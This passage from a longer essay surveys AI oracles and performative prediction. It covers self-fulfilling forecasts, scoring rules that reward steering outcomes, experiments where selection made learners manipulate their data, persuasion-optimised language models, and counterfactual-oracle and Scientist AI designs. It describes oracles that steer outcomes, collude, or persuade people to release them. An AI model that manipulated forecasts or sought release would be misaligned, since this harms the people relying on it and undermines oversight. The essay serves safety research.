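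The paper also identifies a weakness that is consistent with the experiments above. A model trained on such records may talk fluently about a plan but judge poorly whether a particular step will work with a particular tool, or how to recover when it fails. Small errors can take the model into situations that the people it learned from never faced, so it has no examples to follow. This matters more for a system that has to carry out a long task than for an oracle that forecasts one, but it also affects an oracle if people rely on its advice about how to act in unfamiliar conditions.

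In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton give more weight to acting, which they describe as a primary way of learning because the result of any action can contradict the expectation behind it. They also argue that intelligence and agency evolved together. Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input.

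The evolutionary argument explains how animals came to understand causes, but it does not rule out other ways of learning about them, such as from written records, which animals did not have. AlphaZero learned by acting, but only in simulated games whose rules its developers had supplied, so its actions affected nothing outside the computer. An oracle could learn the same way wherever people have an accurate simulator, but they usually lack one for a new drug or a banking system under stress.

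Developers increasingly train AI systems on the results of the systems' own tool use as well as on human records, so the success of current systems doesn't show whether a system can learn what actions do without acting. *The Cartesian Cut* leaves open whether human records are sufficient for robust general-purpose agency. Mitchell's stronger claim, that causal understanding *can't* come from passive observation, is false if it means that the learner itself must intervene, because a learner only needs data that somebody's interventions, or suitable assumptions, have made informative. A passive oracle will be weakest at predicting the effects of actions that nobody has tried or that people took for reasons they didn't record.

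A bank forecaster trained only on old records has no examples of depositors reading its forecasts, because nobody has tried publishing them. But its records may well include bank runs that followed newspaper rumours or a rating agency's downgrade, and it could use these to estimate the effect of publishing a "high risk" forecast.

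## Answers that change what they predict

Premise 2, that an oracle changes nothing in the world, is true of an isolated oracle, but people consult oracles to act on the answers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two examples from hospitals. In one, a model forecasts that a patient will probably die, the doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient dies. In the other, a model forecasts that a patient will soon be readmitted, so staff arrange extra care after discharge, and the patient stays well. Each model only output a number, but the staff's response made the first forecast more likely to come true and the second less likely.

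*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying such a model as an intervention in Pearl's sense, so premise 2 is false for that model. It is harder to say whether training can make an oracle favour some effects over others.

### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect, which he named the self-fulfilling prophecy. One of his examples was a run on a sound bank.

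In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effects, from public ones, which may. They and Simon showed that a public prediction can still be correct if it already allows for its own influence. Such a prediction p is self-consistent, meaning that

P(event | answer = p) = p.

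Here "answer = p" means that someone sets the answer to p and publishes it. If R(p) is the probability of the event once p is public, the condition is R(p) = p.

At least one such p exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability jump. The gap R(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no probability is below 0, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because none is above 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

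Suppose a bank would fail with probability 15 percent if the published forecast were zero, and every ten points added to the forecast frighten enough depositors to add five points to the risk. Then R(p) = 0.15 + 0.5p, and the only self-consistent forecast is 30 percent. Now suppose a regulator rescues any bank with a forecast above 50 percent, which cuts its risk to 10 percent, while every other bank has a risk of 70 percent. Because R jumps at 50 percent, any forecast above 50 percent is too high and any other is too low, so no correct public forecast exists.

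A self-consistent forecast can also be far from what would have happened without it. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Thinking inside the box*, imagines a donor who has written a charity a cheque for £1 million and asks the charity to predict the gift. If the donor always gives one pound less than the charity predicts, the only correct prediction is zero. If the donor gives one pound more, up to a limit of £2 million, the only correct prediction is £2 million. The one-pound adjustment determines the gift, regardless of the amount on the original cheque. Armstrong accepts that real donors seldom behave like this, and that self-fulfilling forecasts in areas such as politics mostly change outcomes that were already close.

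### A startup with three correct forecasts

Continuity guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, but there may be several. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle declines to answer, the startup has a 40 percent chance. If it announces p, the chance becomes

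g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1).

The subtracted part is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so announcing any of these forecasts makes it correct. Announcing 40 percent discourages people enough to lower the chance to 31 percent, even though 40 percent was correct before anyone heard it. If the oracle corrects itself to 31 percent, the chance falls to 23, and further corrections take it to 17, then 14, and eventually to 10.

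The forecast of 80 percent is correct but unstable. Repeated corrections raise a forecast of 82 percent to 90 and lower a forecast of 78 percent to 10. This happens because the slope of g at 0.8 is about 1.17, so each correction enlarges a small error. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slopes are about 0.49 and 0.79, so small errors shrink.

The founder's question about her startup's chance of success has three correct answers, 10, 80 and 90 percent, because whichever of these the oracle announces becomes the actual chance. Her question gives the oracle no basis for choosing among them. Accuracy doesn't settle the choice either. Suppose the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A self-consistent forecast p then has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the 80 percent forecast and 0.09 for both of the others.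 Even a perfectly accurate oracle would therefore have no reason to prefer the 90 percent forecast, which makes the startup likely to succeed, to the 10 percent forecast, which makes it likely to fail.

Someone could instruct the oracle to choose the forecast that is best for people. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, object that this brings back the problem of giving a machine good goals, which oracles were supposed to avoid. The instruction seems harmless in the founder's case, since nearly everyone involved would prefer a forecast of 90 percent. It is harder to follow when a forecast that helps one firm hurts its competitors.

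### Answering with a set

Heitzig wants to remove the oracle's choice among the ways its answer could influence the founder, because a capable system could learn to use that choice for its own ends. He therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance. He doesn't try to stop the answer from influencing her, since she consulted the oracle in order to be influenced.

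An obvious rule would be to report the smallest set C such that the chance of success, once people have read C, lies inside C. But the set containing only 0.1 satisfies this condition, and so does the set containing only 0.9. Neither is smaller than the other, so the oracle would have to choose again. Heitzig's condition is stronger:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C },

where f(C′) is the chance of success if the oracle reports the set C′. A reader who is told C may narrow it down and act on some smaller set C′ inside it. The condition requires that whatever results is still in C, and that C contains nothing that no such reading would produce.

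A smallest set of this kind always exists. To build it, Heitzig starts with the empty answer, which leads to 0.40. He then adds the reaction to an answer of 0.40 alone, which is 0.31, then the reactions to every set made from those two values, and so on. Each step can only add values. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a smallest set that this operation leaves unchanged, though reaching it exactly may take infinitely many steps.

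To apply the rule to the startup, Heitzig assumes that people respond to the middle of the reported range, and that a wide range unsettles them and pulls the result back towards 0.40. The smallest set is then everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the construction starts at 0.40 and the reactions lead downwards from there. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version that starts from the baseline and all three self-consistent forecasts, and it gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

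This range is accurate, but the founder learns little from it. If she and her investors hear it, the chance of success becomes about 41 percent, close to what it would have been if she had never asked. The smallest set is more informative, but it excludes the successful futures only because the startup would begin below 80 percent. Designers have to decide which version to use, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. They must also give the oracle estimates of how people would react to many answers it will never give. Only the estimate for the answer it does give can be checked against an outcome, and Heitzig leaves open how to make these estimates.

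Any fixed rule, even "always report the highest self-consistent forecast", would remove the oracle's discretion. Heitzig's rule also avoids favouring high or low probabilities. That matters most when the designers don't know which outcome is better or shouldn't be the ones to decide. For the startup, a designer could reasonably prefer the simpler rule of reporting the highest forecast.

### How a scoring rule can reward steering

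So far the oracle has aimed only at a correct forecast. Developers usually train a forecaster to minimise a penalty, which is a different aim when the forecast affects the outcome. They normally choose a proper scoring rule, such as the squared penalty or the logarithmic penalty used to train language models. Under such a rule, a forecaster does best on average by reporting its own probability estimate, but this is guaranteed only if the report does not change the outcome.

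The bank whose risk is 0.15 + 0.5p shows what can go wrong. If the forecast is p and the resulting chance of failure is q, the expected squared penalty is q − 2pq + p². Substituting q = 0.15 + 0.5p reduces this to

0.15 + 0.2p.

The penalty is lowest at p = 0. The honest forecast of 30 percent has a penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of zero has a penalty of only 0.15, even though the bank then fails 15 percent of the time. The false forecast has the lower penalty because it calms depositors, which makes the bank's fate easier to predict.

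Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such an improvement into learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to fit. If the bank's risk stayed at 30 percent, changing the forecast from 30 percent to zero would raise the penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. The fall in the bank's risk then lowers the penalty by 0.15, to 0.15. The new forecast describes the bank's risk less accurately than the old one did, but it scores better because it lowered that risk.

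This forecaster happens to help the bank, but the same scoring rule could equally reward harm. If R(p) were 0.35 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast would be 70 percent, and the expected penalty would be 0.35 − 0.2p. The forecaster would then score best by predicting certain failure, which would raise the bank's risk of failure to 85 percent.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast scores better. If outcomes react to the forecast through a randomly drawn smooth function, then under mild conditions a forecast strictly between the extremes almost never both scores best and turns out to be correct. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random reactions, the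 straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. However, these rules penalise errors vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on one might forecast badly where the penalty is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule guarantees this closeness to the truth. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and designed rules that discourage it when users can audit a forecaster and penalise it for failing the audit.

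### Retraining on the results

A forecaster trained on outcomes does not always find the best-scoring forecast. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the older economic problem into machine learning and called it performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data, and using the model then changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens if the developers keep refitting the model.

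Suppose the bank forecaster starts at 90 percent. The bank's risk becomes 60 percent, so the developers refit the forecast to 60. The risk then falls to 45 percent, and with further refits the forecast keeps falling towards 30 percent. Each refit treats the latest data as fixed, so no step rewards the forecaster for changing the bank's risk. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point performatively stable, because the model best fits the data its own use produces. They call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest penalty when its effects on the data are included, as the forecast of zero does here.

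They proved that refitting converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how strongly the slope of the penalty responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the penalty curves. For the bank, ε is 0.5 and γ/β is 1. The founder's startup breaks the condition around 0.8, where the slope of g is above 1, so the result of refitting depends on where it begins. From a first forecast of 70 percent it ends at 10, and from 85 percent it ends at 90. Nothing in this process favours either ending, but the founder's prospects depend on the developers' first guess.

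*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that developers can always efficiently find forecasts that shape outcomes and pass strict tests of validity, and adds that such forecasts are not always desirable. A forecast of 10 percent for the founder's startup would pass these tests. Refitting therefore removes the reward for steering outcomes but still allows forecasts to have large effects on them.

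### Drifting towards manipulation

In 2019 the researcher Abram Demski turned these worries into a story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a general prediction machine, and people begin to ask whether it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. The story's point is that it may do so even though nobody programmed it to look for such prophecies and it learns in roughly the ordinary way, through small adjustments that reduce error.

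A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose a forecaster predicts failure for a fraction f of banks, equal to the share that failed in the previous round. Readers trust the forecasts so much that they all come true, except that 1 percent of the banks forecast to survive fail through bad luck. The share that fails is then f + 0.01(1 − f), slightly more than f, so the forecaster raises f to match. If f starts at 10 percent, it reaches 67 percent after a hundred rounds and 96 percent after three hundred. Forecasts of failure become more common because they come true slightly more reliably, even though no part of the system compares the effects of different forecasts.

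The forecaster does not need a detailed model of itself either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a predictor that models itself only roughly, from the outside, and suggests that believing very accurate predictors exist could be enough to lead it to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

Armstrong worries most about forecasts that suggest new courses of action. In one example, the owner of a small company with a steady profit asks an AI to predict next year's profit, and it answers "zero". The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the company, which makes the forecast true. If the AI answers "ten million dollars", the owner looks for the one project that could earn that much and puts everything into it. Armstrong also imagines a profit forecast whose digits spell out "SUPERINT", prompting the owner to build a superintelligence that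 delivers exactly that profit.

A commenter objected that a predictor trained on past sequences could not discover such tricks, since the sequences contain none. Armstrong replied that it could learn them gradually. People already change their behaviour a little in response to ordinary forecasts, so training could favour the most self-confirming ones and gradually strengthen that tendency. This process could plausibly produce the forecast of zero that leads the company to close. The coded message is a much less plausible result, because the small adjustments leading to it would produce many strings of digits that persuade nobody. A system that could work out such a message by reasoning about its readers would not need the small steps, but it would need some reason to look for the message.

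### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning algorithms exploit their influence on the data they later receive. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. They worried that a harmless-looking change to the training method could lead a learner to start acting on a hidden incentive.

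In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The intended solution is to predict zero for both. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other is exactly zero in the next round. Doing this raises the expected penalty in the current round by at least 0.25 but makes the other number fully predictable in the next. Learners trained in the ordinary way, by small adjustments that reduce the current penalty, almost never used this strategy.

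Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method developers use to tune learning systems. It runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. The penalty stayed the same, and each learner still adjusted itself only to the current round. With large populations, the learners now often sacrificed accuracy in the current round for easier rounds later. Those that happened to make their own next rounds easier had better scores when the program made copies, so their behaviour spread.

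Another test was a prisoner's dilemma that each learner played against its own previous move. Cooperating lost the learner half a point at once and gained it a full point in the next round. The designers set the learners to maximize only the current round's reward, so they should never have cooperated. Ordinary learners passed this test too, and population-based training again led to frequent failures. Q-learning, a standard method, failed in three of five runs even without a population, cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. It estimated the immediate reward of each move from experience. Because it usually repeated its last move, cooperation tended to come just after cooperation, when rewards were high, so it overestimated the immediate reward of cooperating. The gambling models that Ortega and colleagues studied made a similar mistake by treating their own choices as evidence about the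 machine.

Krueger and colleagues largely prevented these failures by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. But with ten learners and very frequent copying, cooperation still reached 20 percent.

The same remedy did not work well in the paper's most realistic experiment, a simulated news service. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on what the service showed them. Over 20 runs with 20 learners each, recommenders given population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. Population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, and less change below that level, so the problem would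 be easy to miss in tests of weak systems.

Krueger and colleagues made influence possible in each of these toy worlds, so the experiments don't show how often real forecasters steer outcomes. They do show that selecting the best performers can reward steering even when each learner minimizes only its current error. A company that runs several versions of a bank forecaster and keeps the one with the best published record is doing much the same thing as population-based training.

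### Models selected for persuasion

A large experiment measured how much an AI's words persuade people and, separately, how much more they persuade when they are selected for their effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, participants rated how much they agreed with a statement on a scale out of 100. The researchers assigned people to models at random and compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

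One part of the trial compared models with and without training for persuasion. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a separate reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the language model wrote at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. In the comparison group, the same language model replied without this selection. Across a small and a large version of the open model Llama, selection added 2.32 points to the average change in opinion. For the small version, which can run on a laptop, the average change rose from about 6 points to about 9.

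The language model had the same parameters in both groups, so inspecting it alone would have revealed no difference between them. The extra points therefore came from a selector that judged replies by their expected effect on people. The model already had a considerable effect without the selector, but adding it meant that the combined system chose its outputs for their outcomes, as an agent does.

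However, the researchers told the model to persuade in both groups, so the comparison group was not a neutral oracle and the 6 points don't measure the effect of plain answers to questions. When the researchers instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the gain was only 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. For commercial models such as GPT-4.5, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

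As a side effect, selection reduced the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' replies by 2.22 percentage points. The reward model seems to have favoured replies with many checkable claims, and in this trial the conditions that produced the most claims tended to produce less accurate ones. Falsehood itself did not seem to make replies more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Developers who select an oracle for its effect on readers could likewise make it less truthful without rewarding it for lying.

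Later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI, again told to persuade, with skilled human persuaders, including professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actions as well as opinions, with 14,779 people. The AI got people to sign real petitions and give money to charity, but its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour. A bank run depends on what depositors do with their money, so a forecaster's effect on their opinions would be a poor guide to whether it could start one.

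## Training a predictor so that its effects do not shape it

A bank forecast that people act on will have effects, whatever the forecaster's internal design. But designers can try to keep those effects from influencing which forecaster training produces. If they succeed, training will never favour a forecast because it calms or alarms depositors, though published forecasts will still have those effects.

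In a forum discussion of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter explained why this might be enough. A powerful agent is worrying because it can adjust its outputs to reach the same outcome even if people respond differently. An oracle's answers depend on a standard such as truth, which stays the same whatever people plan to do with the answers. If people respond differently, the outcome changes, and the oracle does nothing to restore the old one.

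The commenter also placed training methods on a scale. At one end, developers might train a system on a company's share price for years while it takes several actions a second. At the other end, the training score depends only on the system's outputs, not on anything they cause. The commenter thought the first method would almost certainly produce a powerful agent and the second was much less likely to.

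This argument sets aside self-fulfilling forecasts, as the commenter admitted. They are the hardest case because their truth depends on how people respond. The argument also doesn't show that an oracle's effects are harmless, since an honest warning that a bank is weak can start a run just as a manipulative one can. It only gives a reason to expect that an oracle won't work around people's efforts to prevent the harm.

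### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an early design of this kind, the counterfactual oracle. It assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, wants to escape, and could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

Someone asks the oracle about a quantity F that people can measure later, such as a company's profit. The oracle produces an answer o, and a random draw then selects one of two outcomes. Usually, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and people read o only afterwards. Occasionally, an erasure occurs and nobody ever reads o. In that case, an automatic system stores the answer, waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

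Let I be 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and let S(F, o) be a proper scoring rule. The reward is I × S(F, o). If erasures have probability ε, the expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, o) | erasure] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever the oracle writes, so the oracle gains nothing by frightening or flattering its readers. In the first term, nobody reads the answer, so o can't affect F, and a proper scoring rule then makes the honest expectation E(F | erasure) the best answer. The oracle also gains no reward by trying to talk people into releasing it, because an answer can only persuade people who read it, and the reward is fixed at zero whenever they do.

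The bank whose risk of failure is 0.15 + 0.5p after a published forecast of p shows the difference. An oracle scored on its published forecasts does best by announcing zero, which is false but calms depositors. Now suppose that the risk is 20 percent when nobody publishes anything, and that one answer in a hundred is an erasure. The expected squared penalty becomes

0.01 × (0.2 − 0.4p + p²),

which is lowest at p = 0.2, the honest answer for an unread forecast. The number 0.5, which described how strongly depositors react, no longer appears in the formula.

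The argument assumes that the oracle can't influence the random draw or the automatic scorer. It doesn't require the oracle to seek reward. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether a simple sequence predictor would work instead, and Armstrong (2019) answered in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it would.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies, whose undisturbed profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a prediction was public, the company made 70 percent of its undisturbed profit plus 60 percent of the prediction. The oracle was a small neural network with 128 hidden units that learned only from erasures, when its prediction was hidden. Its error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones. For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the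 profit to 7.8. A self-consistent prediction would have been 10.5.

The design has two practical drawbacks. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle learns nothing from the other ninety-nine, although one erasure can cover several questions. Somebody must also find the correct answer whenever the oracle's is erased. If a doctor asks whether a treatment will work and the answer is erased, the hospital has to try the treatment without seeing what the oracle predicted.

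Erasures also fail if people can get an answer elsewhere. Suppose that after each erasure the bank's managers ask a second oracle the same question and read its reply. The first oracle's best answer then forecasts a world that the second has influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again, but that rule would be hard to enforce in a market with several vendors. Each vendor would draw its erasures separately, so its rivals' forecasts would still be public when its own were erased. If all the oracles tended to predict failure for the same bank, each could score well on a failure that the others had helped to cause. One critic in the forum discussion thought that counterfactual questions basically stop working once AI systems collude.

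Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a cruder design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. People read its answers before they are scored, so the oracle is still rewarded for self-fulfilling answers, but it has few ways to exploit this. Splitting a long answer among several such oracles would undo the protection. Even if every five-bit message is safe, two oracles supplying five bits each can produce 1,024 combined messages, and some of those may not be safe.

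### Forecasts for a world without the forecast

Heitzig objects that asking a predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer produces a forecast for the wrong world. Anyone who reads "the risk is 20 percent, assuming that nobody reads this" can see that the assumption is false. In the bank example, publishing the 20 percent forecast raises the risk to 25 percent, so depositors who rely on it underestimate their danger.

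The objection has no force when readers can't affect the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather. It is also weaker for warnings than for other forecasts. A hospital that asks which patients will soon be readmitted wants to know who would come back *without* extra care, so that it can provide that care. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want the predictions to be self-negating. It proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the oracle plans with. But Heitzig's objection holds for a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money, who needs a forecast for the world in which other depositors have read it too.

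It is also uncertain what such training would produce inside the oracle. Rubi and Johannes think that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but only to the degree that they become blind to the consequences of their predictions. They add that some counterfactuals nobody knows how to implement are safer than the ones people can implement. They knew of no way to structure training that would make an oracle more likely to be completely blind to its impact.

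### The Scientist AI predictor

LawZero is trying to design such a training process for its Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the system's central component, a predictor that takes a statement y and a context x and outputs Q(y | x), the probability that y is true given x. The predictor is a consulted oracle, since people and programs are meant to use its answers, but its training never depends on the effects of those answers.

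A language model trained to continue human writing learns to write as people do, including when they boast, threaten or lie. The designers therefore first turn most of the training text into records of who said what, where and when, which they call contextualization. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain page claimed in 2025 that the Earth is flat, which is true even though the claim is false. They reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that if someone flooded the internet with flat-Earth pages, ordinary training would produce a model that claims the Earth is flat. A model trained on contextualized records would mainly learn more about the people who make that claim.

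The predictor still has to work out which claims are true. Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the system must consider the truth of x as one possible explanation of the record. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 2 percent of banks are insolvent, and that a newspaper reports insolvency for 60 percent of insolvent banks and 3 percent of solvent ones. After one report, the probability that the bank is insolvent is

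(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.29.

A report from a second, equally reliable newspaper that made its own enquiries would raise this to 0.89, while a report from one that copied the first would leave it at 0.29. The details about sources help the predictor distinguish these cases. A user can then ask what a newspaper would report about the bank, or whether the bank is insolvent, and get different answers.

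The training target is a Bayesian posterior, P_n, obtained by starting with a broad prior that favours simpler causal models of the world and updating it on a fixed set of n records. The training objective J measures how far Q is from P_n and equals zero only when they agree everywhere. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it depends only on the prior, the available models and the data. It can still be wrong if the data are poor.

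A critic in the forum discussion worried that a superintelligent system could choose between several world models that fit the data equally well but imply different answers. The posterior P_n leaves no such choice, because it averages over the models according to their probabilities. But nobody can compute P_n exactly, so a real predictor can only approximate it, and the critic's worry still applies to the errors in that approximation.

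For hard questions, another component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. Fornasiere and colleagues do not require the Explainer to be neutral, because the predictor checks its proposals.

### What consequence invariance rules out

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the objective, the update rule or the choice among saved versions may favour a predictor because of what happens when people receive its answers. This rules out both scoring published forecasts and keeping the version that performed best in use. Selection of this second kind led Krueger and colleagues' learners to manipulate their surroundings. The predictor may still learn about the consequences of its answers, and may even forecast a run that its own answer would cause.

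Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Let σQ be the predictor that results from making the same swap in the questions put to Q. Training is consequence-invariant if, at every update and for every such σ,

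P(Q becomes Q′) = P(σQ becomes σQ′).

A training rule that favoured predictors for making coins land heads would fail this condition, because it would not equally favour their mirror images, which make coins land tails.

A toy example in the paper applies the same symmetry to a predictor's behaviour. A marker starts at 0 on a line and moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, within limits of 25 and 75 percent, so announcing any forecast within the limits makes it correct. To drive the marker to +10, the predictor could announce 75 percent everywhere to the left of +10 and 25 percent to the right, which means announcing 75 percent at both +5 and −5. An invariant predictor cannot do this, because under the left–right swap, 75 percent at +5 requires 25 percent at −5. It can, however, announce 25 percent at +5 and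 75 percent at −5, and so hold the marker near 0.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A preference for keeping things as they are might get past the condition in the same way. They also note that the protection is stronger where the world has more symmetries that ordinary language can describe, but they don't analyse how many it has. They impose the condition on the training process rather than on every predictor along the way, because a network with random parameters makes lopsided errors and will almost certainly fail it. They say that even for training, the condition is hard to verify by observing behaviour.

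### Releasing an answer

A forecast can change what it predicts, so the design treats the release of an answer as an intervention. The predictor learns to estimate, for example, how likely a bank would be to fail if the system released q as the probability of its failure. In Pearl's notation, the context of this question includes do(answer = q). The intervention may change estimates of later events but not of earlier ones, since publishing a forecast can't alter last year's accounts. The predictor therefore describes how depositors would react to each possible forecast, but doesn't choose which one they will see.

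Code around the predictor, called a scaffold, makes that choice. It looks for a self-consistent answer, which for the bank in the example is 30 percent. If there are several such answers, or none, it follows rules that people wrote and can audit. This meets Heitzig's objection, because the answer describes the world in which people have read it. Heitzig offers his set-valued answers as a rule that would leave the scaffold no discretion.

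The scaffold also acts as a guardrail. The designers specify a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates the probability of H if an answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by at least a threshold α, where the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. If releasing a forecast would raise the probability of a banking crisis from 1 to 2 percent, the log-odds would rise by 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the forecast. The scaffold therefore selects outputs for their consequences. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the selection follows explicit rules rather than preferences hidden in a network.

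All this requires good estimates of what would follow from answers the system never gives. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals an open problem. One suggestion in the 2026 paper is to create small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and add the results to the training data.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never rewards harm could still produce a harmful predictor by bad luck. The main theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper bound on the probability of this. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering.

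The theorem groups all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal values of the training objective J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band, at any stage. Then

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

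In the proof, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most R_shell before training, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell afterwards. Training also moves predictors between bands, but the overall share is an average of the shares in each band, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If C_bad were a billion or R_shell were one in a thousand, with the other factor unchanged, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite, so its usefulness depends entirely on the reasons for thinking that both factors are small.

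Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. In one example, a chatbot gradually does severe psychological damage to a hundred users while the predictor serves as its guardrail. The predictor would have to pass harmful replies as safe about a hundred times per user. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000. They offer this figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

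If the errors are not independent, R_shell could be much larger, because a single flaw, such as an inability to recognise slow manipulation, might cause all 10,000 of them. If one predictor in ten thousand had that flaw, R_shell could be one in ten thousand. The bound would then rule nothing out if training could multiply this share ten thousandfold.

An appendix gives a more careful calculation. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension per question. If all directions are equally likely and m of the d dimensions concern the harm, an average share m/d of the total squared error falls on those dimensions. The probability that the share reaches some larger value v is at most exp(−dD/2), where

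D = v ln(v / (m/d)) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v) / (1 − m/d)).

With the invented values d = 10,000, m = 100 and v = 0.05, D is about 0.041 and the probability is below 1 in 10^89. Even if training multiplied the probability by a trillion, it would still be negligible. But real networks don't err equally in all directions, because they tend to get similar questions wrong together. Bengio and colleagues accept that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the training loss.

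R_shell also concerns networks that nobody has ever seen. A network with random parameters almost never predicts well, so before training the low-loss bands contain only the rare networks that do so by chance. It is far from obvious that most of these would be harmless. A commenter in the forum discussion said that people probably don't consider drawing random parameters until a network predicts well to be safer than ordinary training.

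### Dangers outside the bound

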